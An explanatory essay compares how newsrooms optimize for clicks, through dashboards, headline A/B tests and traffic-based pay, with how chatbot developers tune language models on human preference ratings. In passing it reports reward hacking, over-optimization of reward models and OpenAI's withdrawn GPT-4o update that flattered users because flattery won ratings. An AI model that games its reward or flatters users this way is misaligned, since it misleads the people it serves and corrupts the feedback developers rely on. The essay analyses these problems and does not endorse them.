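# What metric-driven newsrooms reveal about optimizing generative systems for engagement

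## How newsrooms measure attention and how generative systems are tuned to it

Audience engagement means the measurable ways people respond to content, such as clicking on it, reading on, sharing it, rating it or coming back for more. For about two decades, news organisations have used these measurements to choose headlines, place stories and, in some cases, set writers' pay. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now collect similar signals. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, log clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and train later versions of the model partly on the results. Newsrooms began optimizing for audience response years earlier, and researchers have studied the consequences.

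### What newsrooms count

The simplest count is the pageview, one loading of a page in a browser. According to the glossary of Chartbeat, which sells audience-tracking software to publishers, reloading a page counts as a second pageview, and so does leaving and coming back. Click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times it was shown. If 1,000 visitors see a headline and 40 click on it, the CTR is 4%.

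Neither number measures whether anyone read the story. Engaged time is an attempt to do so. Chartbeat's software checks every second for scrolling, mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and adds up the active seconds. According to Chartbeat, Google Analytics measures the time between one page load and the next, whether or not the visitor was still at the screen. Engaged time still involves some guesswork. In an example from Optimizely's *Measure average attention time, engagement rate, and scroll depth*, a reader who scrolls for 7 seconds and then stops is credited with 12, because the software assumes 5 more seconds of attention.

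Return visits reflect habit. Chartbeat counts a visitor as "returning" after more than one visit in 30 days, and as "loyal" after visits on at least eight of the last 16 days.

An analytics dashboard puts these figures on one screen, mostly in real time. On Chartbeat's, the basic number is how many people have a page open at that moment (a forgotten tab counts for up to two hours). Green and red arrows mark stories gaining or losing readers faster than the average page. A score out of ten compares a story's audience with the site's usual audience for that hour and day. Chartbeat also puts a "retaining" badge on stories with high engaged time or many onward clicks, and in its glossary it advises editors to push such stories to the biggest audience possible. *Data-Driven Editorial?*, Petre's account of fieldwork at Chartbeat, The New York Times and the blog publisher Gawker Media, reports that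 dashboards are now nearly universal in newsrooms.

### How a headline test runs

In a headline A/B test, a publisher shows randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same story and compares their clicks. Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, interviewed ten people in the American news business who work with these tests and found little variation in the procedure. A writer or editor drafts the candidates, often two to five, and loads them into testing software, which shows one to each homepage visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. The test usually runs until one headline leads by more than chance would explain. In two of the newsrooms, the software then automatically showed the winner to everyone. In the others, an editor usually looked at the result and decided which headline to use.

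An editor at The New York Times told reporters for ProPublica's *When Machines Learn by Experimenting on Us* that headline tests there sometimes produced a winner within minutes and sometimes took an hour. The newspaper later said that it shows each headline to half of readers for about half an hour, in a description quoted by the blog post *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021).

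When a test splits readers evenly between two headlines, half the audience gets the weaker one until the test ends. Commercial tools therefore use a method called Thompson sampling to move readers towards the leader while the test is still running. Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology* gives the example of three headlines that, based on the data so far, have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the best. The next readers see them in those proportions, and the software updates the chances as clicks come in.

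Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works*, the manual of a competing tool that accepts up to ten headlines per story, describes the arithmetic. For each headline, the software counts the visitors who clicked and those who saw it but did not, then uses these counts to compute a probability curve (a beta distribution) over the headline's possible click rates. If 40 of 1,000 visitors click on one headline and 50 of 1,000 click on another, the second has roughly an 86% chance of being truly better, which Parse.ly grades as "fair" and worth weighing against editorial judgment. The same click rates over 3,000 visitors each would give about 97%, a "high" grade. Small sites often have too few visitors, and some in Hagar and Diakopoulos's sample had given up testing for that reason.

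Everywhere in that sample, editors could still veto any headline they thought inaccurate. Most interviewees also disliked clickbait (headlines that win clicks by exaggerating or withholding information, so that the story does not deliver what they promise) and tended to regard it as a thing of the past. One was less sure, having heard from reporters who deliberately wrote clickbait headlines to win tests and get more views. Chartbeat tries to address the problem by scoring headlines on a mixture of CTR and reading time. Researchers could use large collections of past tests, such as the public archive of the website Upworthy, to study how often winning headlines mislead.

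### Why clicks were worth money

A site that sells advertising space earns more when more pages load, whatever visitors think of the story. In 2013 the satirical newspaper The Onion ran a fake column under the name of a CNN editor, explaining that a story about the singer Miley Cyrus had led CNN's site that morning because it would raise traffic and therefore advertising revenue. Some publishers passed this incentive on to their staff. Gawker Media and The Oregonian paid writers partly by traffic, according to Petre's 2015 report for the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Under the strictest such contracts, called pay-per-click, a writer's fee depends on each article's pageviews.

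Most online advertising money then went to platforms like Google and Facebook, which took 85% of it according to Harvard D3's *The Times' digital path forward*. The article also quotes the January 2017 strategy paper in which The New York Times declared itself "a subscription-first business" with no interest in a pageviews arms race. Fortune (2017) pointed out at the time that a paper concentrating on people who can pay a monthly fee may lose some of its wider reach. By the third quarter of 2026 the Times had 13.76 million subscribers, according to Owen (2026), *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*.

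Few publishers can match that, but many are trying. *Subscriptions Are Rising at Big News Publishers* reports that 76% of publishers in the Reuters Institute's survey for 2026 named subscriptions and memberships as a revenue focus, and 68% named display advertising. Passing traffic has also become harder to get. Google search sent news sites a third fewer visitors in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*.

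A subscriber pays the same whether or not they click a particular headline. The publisher needs subscribers to keep finding the site worth the fee, so it still relies on measured behaviour but gives more weight to return visits and reading time and less to raw pageviews.

### Tuning a language model on human response

A language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text, and at that stage it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, much of it based on human judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

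*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the InstructGPT team trained a language model with the help of 40 hired contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) made high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own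 labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

The reward model turns comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two answers to the same prompt, the model's probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. The scores are relative, and Lambert stresses that the preferred answer is often not correct, just better than the others on the screen. A headline test has the same limit, since it finds the best of the headlines somebody wrote.

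To keep the last step from over-optimizing the reward, developers usually subtract from it a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the version it started from. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the preferred and rejected answers. All of these methods are forms of preference fine-tuning.

Chatbot users, as well as contractors, supply these judgments by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. Lambert raises the possibility of also using signals that users never meant as ratings, such as asking for a new answer or closing the tab.

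Audience response also informs the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Staff run a candidate model through test sets in mathematics, coding and chat, and through safety tests that can block a launch. Experienced testers talk to it and judge whether its manner seems right. OpenAI then gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns before deciding whether to launch. The company published this account after it withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days of launch. The update had done well in its A/B test but was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

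### The two loops side by side

| | Newsroom | Language-model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | A handful of headlines that writers and editors draft | Many answers sampled from the model |
| Audience response | Clicks, reading time, return visits | Thumbs, side-by-side choices, usage |
| Where staff see it | Analytics dashboard | Product metrics from the A/B test |
| How it reaches the producer | Traffic-based pay, including pay-per-click | Training reward |
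| Who can refuse the winner | Editor | Reviewer of model behaviour |

Some of these pairs match more closely than others. InstructGPT's contractors were a paid panel following instructions, so a newspaper's closest equivalent would be a focus group. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users are much closer to clicks. The difference between pay and reward may matter a good deal, because a writer on a pay-per-click contract can decide that a clickbait headline is not worth the money, whereas a training update raises the probability of whatever scored well. An editor also approves or rejects one headline at a time, while a reviewer approves or rejects a model that will write answers nobody at the company has seen.

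Reporters who wrote clickbait to win tests were doing what machine-learning researchers call reward hacking, which means scoring well on a signal without serving its purpose.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Clicks and thumbs-up ratings are proxies, measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, such as informed readers or helpful answers. A proxy can serve its goal well, as when the more informative of two headlines draws more readers. The Times editor who spoke to ProPublica recalled a test in which "Thirteen of his family died from Ebola. He lived." raised readership by 1,006 percent over "Life after a plague destroyed his world."

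Pushing optimization further causes problems. In an invented example, a news story reports that a council has voted to raise water charges by 4%. The accuracy score is an editor's mark out of ten for how faithfully the headline conveys the story.

| Headline (all figures invented) | CTR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Council meets on utilities | 2% | 4 |
| Council votes on water charges | 3% | 6 |
| Water bills to rise 4% in April | 4% | 9 |
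| Water bills to soar in April | 5% | 5 |
| The council's secret plan for your water bill | 6% | 1 |

If a newsroom drafts only the top three headlines and serves the one with the highest click-through rate, it also serves the most accurate one. Click-through rate rises from 2% to 4%, and the accuracy score rises from 4 to 9. If it drafts all five and follows the same rule, click-through rate reaches 6% but accuracy falls to 1. If an editor rejects every headline with an accuracy score below 7, the newsroom serves the third headline again, and click-through rate drops from 6% to 4%.

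This is usually called Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why the decline comes late. A system's possible behaviours form a region with walls. Far from the walls, the direction that raises the proxy fastest can also raise the true goal. At a wall the path has to turn, and the new direction may lead away from the goal. The water headlines fit this loosely. Being specific earned clicks until there was nothing more specific to say, and then extra clicks had to come from exaggeration.

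In theory, optimizing for a proxy does not always reduce quality. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), much depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal, and on how often that gap is extreme. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the gap, choosing the top scorers keeps improving results. As extreme gaps become more common than extreme quality, selecting strongly on the proxy first becomes useless and then harmful. For headlines, the worry is wording that draws enormous numbers of clicks for reasons unrelated to the story.

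Lambert goes further for language models and considers over-optimization unavoidable, because the reward is a learned approximation of what people want. In an experiment Lambert cites, Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then tuned a language model against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Both reward models were trained on judgments from the same pool, so the test does not measure how far either was from what users need.

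None of this settles what happens in practice, where editors intervene, readers learn to distrust a site, and developers change their reward signals. The first question is whether optimizing for engagement changes the content or only selects among things people would have written anyway. If it does change the content, the next question is whether the change lasts. A misleading headline on a slow afternoon is a concession to traffic, but the norm has shifted once writers regard such headlines as good work and keep writing them after the pressure eases. Countermeasures such as an editor's veto, a different metric, or a ban on traffic bonuses need separate tests, since each loses clicks and someone has to accept that loss.

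## What researchers saw inside newsrooms with analytics dashboards

To learn which headlines editors would have been embarrassed to publish ten years earlier, and why the embarrassment wore off, researchers have to watch journalists at work and talk to them. A website shows only the headlines its editors chose. Two sociologists did this kind of research at length in the early 2010s, when dashboards were still new to many newsrooms. *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) describes life at Chartbeat, Gawker Media and The New York Times. *Metrics at Work* (Christin) compares web newsrooms in the United States and France. *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) reexamines both sets of notes together. Hagar and Diakopoulos did their interviews on headline testing a few years after the fieldwork.

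| Study | People and places | Dates | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petre | Chartbeat staff | August 2013 to January 2014 | Observation in the office, 22 interviews |
| Petre | Gawker Media writers, editors and a few executives | February to July 2014 (group chats) | 30 interviews, five days of watching staff group chats |
| Petre | New York Times staff | 2011 to 2015 | 23 interviews, no access to the newsroom |
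| Christin | Eight web newsrooms in New York and Paris | 2011 to 2015 | More than 500 hours of observation, 101 interviews |
| Hagar and Diakopoulos | Nine people at American publishers, one at a software vendor | August and September 2018 | Ten interviews by Skype |

Fieldwork like this is good at finding mechanisms, because a researcher sitting beside an editor can watch them check the dashboard and rewrite a headline, then ask why. It can't reliably measure how much dashboards changed the average story. Newsrooms didn't get dashboards at random, and Gawker, the most enthusiastic user of the three companies, also attracted people who liked to compete. Petre left open whether metrics change news content and called for studies that compare the content systematically. She also had to let Chartbeat review her quotations. It removed two of 29 and cut a line or phrase from three more, which she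 says did not substantially change her findings.

### How Chartbeat won editors over

Print journalists took little interest in audience research and judged a story mainly by what colleagues and bosses thought of it. *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (Christin, 2014) quotes the historian Robert Darnton, who worked at The New York Times in the 1960s: "We really wrote for one another." Chartbeat had to sell its analytics to people with that training, many of whom feared that software would overrule them.

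Its staff dealt with the fear partly by deferring to editors. In a meeting that Petre watched, an employee showed a client its most valuable source of traffic and added, "you already know it intrinsically, but the data confirms it". The company also chose not to offer advice on what to write and where to put it on the page, though it could have built that feature. Employees repeatedly told her a cautionary tale about a competitor, Visual Revenue, whose software did give such advice. The software had recommended that The Sun, a British tabloid, put the election of a new pope at the bottom of its homepage, below a story about the singer Katy Perry. The Sun's digital editor told a conference that he had to ignore recommendations like that every day.

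During the fieldwork, Chartbeat launched a new dashboard. Its top corner showed engaged time and recirculation, which is the share of visitors who go on to a second page. The company presented both as measures that favour serious journalism. But many editors and writers mostly watched the live visitor count, which appeared on a dial like a speedometer. Petre asked an employee whether engaged time explained why editors found the product addictive. The employee said no, and attributed the addictiveness to fear about traffic in a very hard industry.

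Chartbeat's clients paid for a maximum number of simultaneous visitors, and the company deliberately let the dial's needle stick when a site exceeded its limit. One client with a limit of 2,000 said that when the dial showed 1,999, the staff liked to imagine that the real figure was 2,450 or 5,150. Chartbeat's sales staff saw this as part of the appeal. They also softened bad news. When a graph showed that hardly anyone opened a second page on one client's site, a Chartbeat employee said this wasn't really a problem, because the first page gave people so much to look at. Chartbeat had a commercial interest in how its measurements made journalists feel, and some newsrooms were getting a more cheerful picture of their audience than the data supported.

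Petre's 2021 book, *All the News That's Fit to Click*, compares these features to those of addictive games, with their instant feedback and constantly changing scores. In Accept All Changes' *The Chartbeat Needle and the Damage Done*, a former editor at Slate, an American online magazine, recalls opening the dashboard as soon as a piece was published. If readers stayed away, the editor doubted the headline, the artwork and even the decision to commission the piece, though no manager had asked for any of this. This is one person's memory, but it describes how a dashboard could influence story choice without bonuses or pressure from managers.

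### Rankings at Gawker

At Gawker Media, a screen called the Big Board hung over the reception desk on the editorial floor and listed the posts with the most readers at that moment across all the company's sites. Shortly before Petre arrived, the company had added a leaderboard that ranked writers by the unique visitors they had brought in over the previous 30 days. Red and green arrows showed who was falling and who was rising, and anyone could look up the ranking online.

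Pay also depended on traffic. Each site had a monthly growth target, and a site that beat it received a bonus for its editor to divide among the writers. The company also calculated each writer's salary per thousand unique visitors, and writers whose figure stayed above $20 for long risked losing their jobs. A hypothetical writer earning $5,000 a month would have needed at least 250,000 unique visitors a month to stay within that limit. Because the company based site targets on recent traffic, a very good month made the next target harder to meet.

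Writers learned what drew traffic and did more of it. One listed the reliable subjects on her site, including unhinged letters from brides and friendships between different species of animals. When a short post about the end of a television series did unexpectedly well, the site's editor ordered another for the morning after the final episode and told the writer, "I don't care what you write, but you need to cover it." Hits were hard to predict, so the safest way to get more traffic was to post more often, which one writer compared to buying lottery tickets. The same writer admitted that posting so often left no time for longer, reported stories.

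The staff said that chasing traffic changed what they wrote. Petre did not count or classify posts, so her account shows the direction of the change but not its size.

The rankings also changed whom writers competed with. Writers rarely knew the traffic of rival companies, but they saw their colleagues' figures all day. A staff member at Kotaku, the company's video-game site, didn't know or care how other gaming sites were doing. They wanted to know why Kotaku couldn't grow as fast as the company's sports, gossip and technology sites. Those sites covered far broader subjects, but the leaderboard ranked everyone on the same scale.

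Gawker staff described feeling depressed and desperate when traffic fell, and one writer discussed the numbers with a therapist. Yet many said they had more editorial freedom there than anywhere else, and some who left for established magazines came back. Petre points out that this group was self-selected, and editors could take a site in any direction only while its numbers held up. But she doesn't dismiss the feeling of freedom as a delusion. Gawker's writers faced less editing and fewer style rules than writers at old newspapers, and many found abuse from commenters harder to bear than traffic targets. One editor took screenshots when the site passed 9,000 simultaneous readers, to have proof of doing the job well on days when people were shouting on Twitter.

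Gawker's attempt to reward something other than traffic went badly. Its owner, Nick Denton, wanted writers to talk with readers in the comments, and management told them to take part on at least 80% of their posts. Some writers said they could easily hit the target with replies like "great point!", a clear example of reward hacking. The company then introduced a bonus for good conversation but had no formula for awarding it, and staff who had been paid based on metrics for years doubted that it was fair. When Gawker later moved away from traffic bonuses, it was asking staff to trust subjective judgments they were not used to relying on.

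### The same numbers, read differently

The New York Times also subscribed to Chartbeat, though it kept most reporters away from the dashboard. People there often didn't know how to interpret the figures. One asked Petre whether the difference between 425,000 hits and 372,000 meant anything. An editor complained that there was rarely a fair comparison, since so many other things affect how a story does. Journalists generally agreed that nobody should expect an article on drone strikes to draw as many readers as an article on the television series Game of Thrones, but they had no rule for how much smaller its audience could be and still count as a success.

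Editors could use this uncertainty. One at the Times had to send three reporters to a World Series game, two for the printed paper and one for a blog, and the reporter assigned to the blog was unhappy. The editor asked an analyst for past traffic figures to show the reporter that the blog would have the larger audience. Gawker used the numbers to rank people, but this editor had already made a decision and wanted a number to support it. Several others at the Times described doing the same.

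Gawker and the Times differed in almost every way, so the contrast between them can't isolate the effect of culture. *Counting Clicks* (Christin, 2018) makes a closer comparison between a news site in New York and one in Paris, which Christin calls The Notebook and LaPlace. Both used the same software to measure clicks, according to Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018). Because the French state subsidises the press heavily, Christin expected journalists in Paris to care less about traffic than those in New York.

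She found the opposite. In New York, editors took responsibility for the site's commercial success, while staff writers treated traffic as a technical game with little bearing on their professional identity. In Paris, writers were fixated on their clicks. They took a large audience as a sign that they were shaping public debate, so low numbers upset them for reasons beyond money.

The two newsrooms also divided authority differently. The New York newsroom had clear roles and centralised control. At LaPlace the hierarchy was loose, and each journalist had to work out more or less alone how to respond to the numbers. A larger media group had bought LaPlace in 2011 and was pressing it for more traffic. With only one site per country, the comparison cannot show how much of the contrast comes from France and how much from LaPlace itself. Christin lists a site's country, size, age, finances, management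 and writers' backgrounds among the things that matter. The comparison does rule out the idea that the software alone determines how journalists respond.

Her observations also show that interviews can mislead. Many writers told her that they didn't care about pageviews, but almost all of them checked whether they were in the day's ten most-read articles. At some sites, writers who resented the pressure made one in every five articles clickbait, which raised their averages and relieved the pressure on the other four. This was a concession to traffic in the strict sense, because the writers still considered the clickbait bad work.

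### How test results turn into rules

Most of the people Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed were staff they call optimizers, who run the testing tool and have titles like growth editor or audience developer. Optimizers choose or approve the headlines that reporters and editors have drafted, then explain the test results, often in a weekly newsletter or a regular meeting.

Editors can veto headlines that miss the point of the story as well as inaccurate ones. One optimizer thought editors were too cautious, and argued that newspapers had been so profitable for so long that they confused being dull with being ethical.

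But the interviewees treated headlines that had passed the accuracy check as interchangeable. In one test at the New York Post, the five candidates included a question about whether watching pornography harms your health and a teaser saying readers would never guess how much of it Americans watch. The first presents the story as a medical question and the second as a surprising statistic. An editor's check for errors doesn't prevent this change of emphasis, so readers' clicks decide which version the public sees. None of the interviewees had given much thought to this.

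Over time, newsrooms turned the winning headlines into rules of thumb, such as including a striking number or quotation, beginning explanatory headlines with "how" or "why", naming important people, and choosing the smartest angle. The rules did not conflict between newsrooms or change once established, so several newsrooms had begun to test less often. One interviewee used the results to train junior writers to find stronger angles "before they even start writing a story". Used this way, the results shape how writers approach a story instead of selecting among finished headlines.

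Optimizers also used test results to settle arguments with editors. One gave the example of an editor who wants a picture of a baby on a story about puppies and babies. Tests show that people click more on puppies, so the optimizer can call the data an "objective third party" and win without challenging the editor's taste. This gives a lot of authority to a narrow measurement. Most tests ran on homepage visitors, but newsrooms usually used the winning version everywhere, partly because their publishing software made it hard to do otherwise. Some interviewees also wondered whether a long headline had won because of its length or for another reason.

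Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed no reporters and observed no newsroom. Their interviewees say that editorial staff raised no serious objections to testing, but testing was the interviewees' own project. In Christin's study, writers' actions didn't match their words even on much smaller matters.

### From a number to a standard

These studies suggest that a measurement of readers becomes a standard for journalists in five steps. The order is an inference, since the evidence for different steps comes from different newsrooms.

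Journalists have to see a metric for it to influence them, and even a little exposure can be enough. At many of the sites Christin visited, editors or data specialists regularly sent writers rankings based on traffic. Reporters at the Times could not open Chartbeat, but they could see the public list of most-emailed articles, and some cited a place at the top of it when demanding a spot on the homepage. An editor complained to Petre that these reporters were misreading the list, but the heads of news desks routinely congratulated reporters whose stories made it.

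Pageview counts also let editors compare articles that would otherwise be hard to rank against each other, such as a court report and a restaurant review. Stanford News quotes Christin's view that this puts articles on a single scale for the first time and so changes the hierarchy among the people who write them.

*Web analytics in the workplace* (Christin, 2015) describes how newsrooms came to use software built to measure readers to measure and rank journalists as well. Editors told Christin that high traffic doesn't prove talent, but that talented journalists tend to have high traffic, and they considered the figures in hiring and promotion. Writers also took the figures personally and felt discouraged when an article flopped. But most editors and journalists still regarded a Pulitzer Prize, which dashboards can't count, as the surest sign of success.

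With repetition, writers apply what they learned from the metrics out of habit, without checking the data. The optimizers' rules of thumb are the clearest example. Petre concluded that editors' judgment at Gawker had become inseparable from their sense of what had drawn readers before. Such a shift in norms is hard to undo because switching off the dashboard doesn't change the staff's idea of a good story.

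Finally, Christin and Petre heard journalists justify their attention to metrics in several ways. Some separated good metrics, such as reading time, from bad ones, such as pageviews. Editors pointed to the rare story that was both ambitious and popular. The Guardian and The New York Times built their own analytics tools, which showed much the same figures as commercial products, though the Times version used the paper's typeface. Some journalists argued that the public makes its needs known through clicks, or that light stories pay for serious ones. Jill Abramson, who edited the Times from 2011 to 2014, used to joke that every advertising-friendly feature was there to support the Baghdad bureau.

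Some of these reasons are good. Newspapers have used lifestyle sections to pay for foreign reporting since long before the web, and a story can't inform people who don't read it. But a newsroom can make the same arguments whether or not the standard has slipped, so its confidence that it uses metrics responsibly is weak evidence that it does.

Reporters at the Times generally thought it fine to use metrics for packaging, such as the time of publication, but wrong to use them to decide what to cover, according to *“Traffic whoring” or simply optimizing?* (Petre, 2022). Holding stories about East Asia until 9 p.m. in New York, when it is morning in Asia, clearly counts as packaging. Other cases are harder because form carries meaning too. In 2013 BuzzFeed told the story of Egypt's revolution in 404 words and a series of animated clips from *Jurassic Park*, and other journalists were appalled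 to see such a serious subject treated this way. Headlines are a borderline case, and newsrooms test them precisely because they count as packaging.

For two weeks in 2012, Gawker gave one writer a day the sole job of posting whatever would draw the most visitors, so that the others could work on better stories. The editor in charge, A. J. Daulerio, called this "traffic-whoring duty". The name suggests that the staff had kept their standards, since a newsroom that thought such posts were good work would have no reason to call it that.

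According to Christin and Petre, newsrooms went from open hostility toward metrics to using them routinely over the 2010s. Their two cases where this acceptance broke down suggest that it depended on managers not being too blunt about money. In December 2012, the editors of LaPlace sent their staff an email headed "the battle for the audience", saying they would evaluate each writer by traffic. The writers replied that they wanted to help the site survive but refused numerical targets, and asked the editors to describe in words what they wanted. Most of the writers eventually left. The site still had fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 and was down to four by 2018, so the email is unlikely to fully explain the departures.

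The second case was faster. In 2019 an investment firm bought the former Gawker sites, and its new chief executive told editors to quadruple pageviews. Management also told Deadspin, the sports site, to drop most of its coverage of politics and culture. Its editor resigned, the company fired her replacement for resisting, and within days the entire editorial staff had quit. The staff had worked with leaderboards for years and defended the non-sports stories partly by arguing that they drew readers. They were also fighting over who controlled the site, so their departure is poor evidence about the effects of metrics alone.

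Both cases complicate the story of growing acceptance, because a newsroom can come to accept its dashboard through turnover, without anyone changing their mind. Journalists who could not accept the metrics tended to leave, and their replacements had often never worked without them.

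## What headline tests reward and what they miss

In the newsrooms that Hagar and Diakopoulos studied, staff used winning headlines as lessons in how to write the next ones. The value of those lessons depends on the quality of the tests. Most publishers keep their test results private, but researchers have obtained the complete records of one American website, Upworthy, and large collections of tests from hundreds of other news sites. Certain kinds of wording reliably won a few more clicks at Upworthy, but much of that advantage shrinks or disappears elsewhere.

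### The Upworthy archive

Upworthy started in 2012 and aimed to win large audiences for "stuff that matters". Its writers looked for existing online material they thought deserved more attention and wrote new headlines for it. By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing its articles more often than those of all mainstream American media combined, according to *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021).

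Upworthy tested every article before promoting it across the site. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then picked the most promising ones to test (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023, *Negativity drives online news consumption*). The archive of these tests contains all 32,487 that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015, with 150,817 versions of headlines and pictures. Upworthy showed these versions 538 million times and visitors clicked 8.2 million times, an average of about 3,600 showings and 54 clicks per version.

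Upworthy's editors watched the results of these tests come in and stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough, without working out beforehand how many visitors it needed. The "significance" column on their dashboard compared a version's clicks with those of versions from earlier tests on the same pages, using a formula that engineers kept changing. It didn't measure whether a lead might be due to chance. Upworthy also placed some of the tested items at the bottom of a page, so the showings include visitors who never scrolled far enough to see the headline.

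Matias and colleagues released the archive in two stages to make it harder for researchers to fish for results. Teams first received a small sample, which they used to form hypotheses and plan their analysis. They got the rest only after reviewers had accepted the plan. Both of the main studies of Upworthy's wording worked this way. (Other researchers have since fine-tuned language models on the archive.)

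### Which words won clicks

Robertson and colleagues received 22,743 tests run by Upworthy, a site that marketed itself as a source of positive news. They dropped the tests in which the headline never varied, most of which compared pictures instead, and analysed the remaining 12,448. They used a dictionary of emotional words to count negative words like "wrong" and "awful" and positive ones like "love" and "beautiful", then compared the headlines that competed for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

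These percentages are relative to a low average click-through rate of 1.39%, or about 1,390 clicks per 100,000 showings. One more negative word would have added about 32 clicks, and one more positive word would have removed about 14. A site that shows headlines 10 million times a day would gain about 3,200 clicks a day from the extra negative word, which is worth having if the word has no downside.

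This effect was too small for an Upworthy editor to detect in a single test. A test would need about 2 million showings of each headline, roughly 600 times what an average version received, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 32 clicks per 100,000 showings at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting the effect requires pooling thousands of tests.

Click-through rates for competing headlines often differed by far more than one word could explain. In one test, a headline asked readers to imagine being raped at work and having their boss try to silence them, while another asked them to give 12 minutes to supporting the troops. The first had a click-through rate of 0.92% and the second 0.21%.

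Words of sadness in headlines raised clicks slightly, words of joy and fear lowered them, and words of anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected fear and anger to raise clicks, because earlier research linked these emotions to sharing. They suggest the results differ because sharing is public and reflects how people want to look, whereas clicking is private.

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, analysed 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. Their statistical model estimates how much each feature adds to a headline's chance of beating its rival. It uses the same formula as the reward models that developers use to tune chatbots, but with the weight of a feature found in only one headline in place of the difference between two reward scores.

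| Feature that only one headline has | Weight | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 0.24 | 56% |
| "He", "she", "it" | 0.22 | 55% |
| A negative word | 0.18 | 54% |
| "A" or "an" | 0.12 | 53% |
| "They", "them" | 0.09 | 52% |
| More characters than its rival | 0.07 | 52% |
| "We", "us", "our" | −0.15 | 46% |

Addressing the reader as "you" had no reliable effect, and neither did positive words. The second result conflicts with the 1% loss that Robertson and colleagues found for positive words. The two teams measured positive words differently, one by their share of the headline and the other by whether any appeared, so the penalty for them is less certain than the gain from negative words.

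The 54% in the table also illustrates the difference between selecting content and changing it. If writers always drafted one headline with a negative word and one without, and the site always published the winner, about 54% of published headlines would be negative instead of 50%. That share would rise much more if writers concluded that negative words win and began putting them in every draft.

*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* covers 43,932 Upworthy headlines and reports that language that brings group identities to mind raised the click rate by 5.9%, compared with 4.3% for negative language. The two together raised it by 9.9%. Negative language about a group the reader doesn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for the reader's own group. At the average click-through rate, a 14.1% increase is about 196 extra clicks per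 100,000 showings. A publisher seeking clicks therefore has a much stronger reason to disparage groups its readers don't belong to than to make its headlines more negative in general.

### The fault in the random assignment

All of these comparisons assume that chance alone decided which headline a visitor saw. In *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (2024), Matias and colleagues warned that this probably wasn't true of 7,004 tests, 22% of the total. Another researcher had noticed that some headlines in the same test were shown a suspiciously unequal number of times.

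The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of a page so that a busy site can deliver them quickly. Upworthy's software was still choosing headlines at random, but between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014 the cache seems to have stored a page with one headline and sent that copy to everyone until it expired, then done the same with the next headline. Visitors at breakfast might all have seen one headline and visitors at lunch another, so a difference in clicks could have come from the time of day. Matias reports that the imbalance varied with the hour at which Upworthy had published the test, as expected if the cache was the cause.

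The archive's creators now advise researchers to exclude these tests from causal research. They contacted the seven teams that had published causal findings based on the archive, and the teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests. None of the findings changed materially, and the results of the negativity study and the study of headline pairs were almost identical. This is reassuring but not surprising, since more than 25,000 tests remained and there is no obvious reason why a cache that mixes up times of day would favour negative words.

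### Other sites, other readers

The fault concerned how well the archive describes Upworthy, but a more serious problem is that Upworthy may not represent other publishers. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, which draws on more than 150,000 headline tests at 398 news platforms, negative language had no effect on engagement on average. The effect varied sharply between platforms, though, and neither their content nor their structure explained why.

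In five experiments with 8,369 participants, people looking for credible news tended to see negative wording as an attempt to manipulate them and became less interested in reading the story. For people looking for enjoyment, the same wording could make a headline more appealing. An earlier version of *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* attributes the differences between platforms to the audiences they attract. This is plausible, but participants reported in surveys how likely they would be to read a story, so applying the explanation to real clicks on 398 platforms is an inference.

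Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences in how strongly individual readers leaned towards negative stories.

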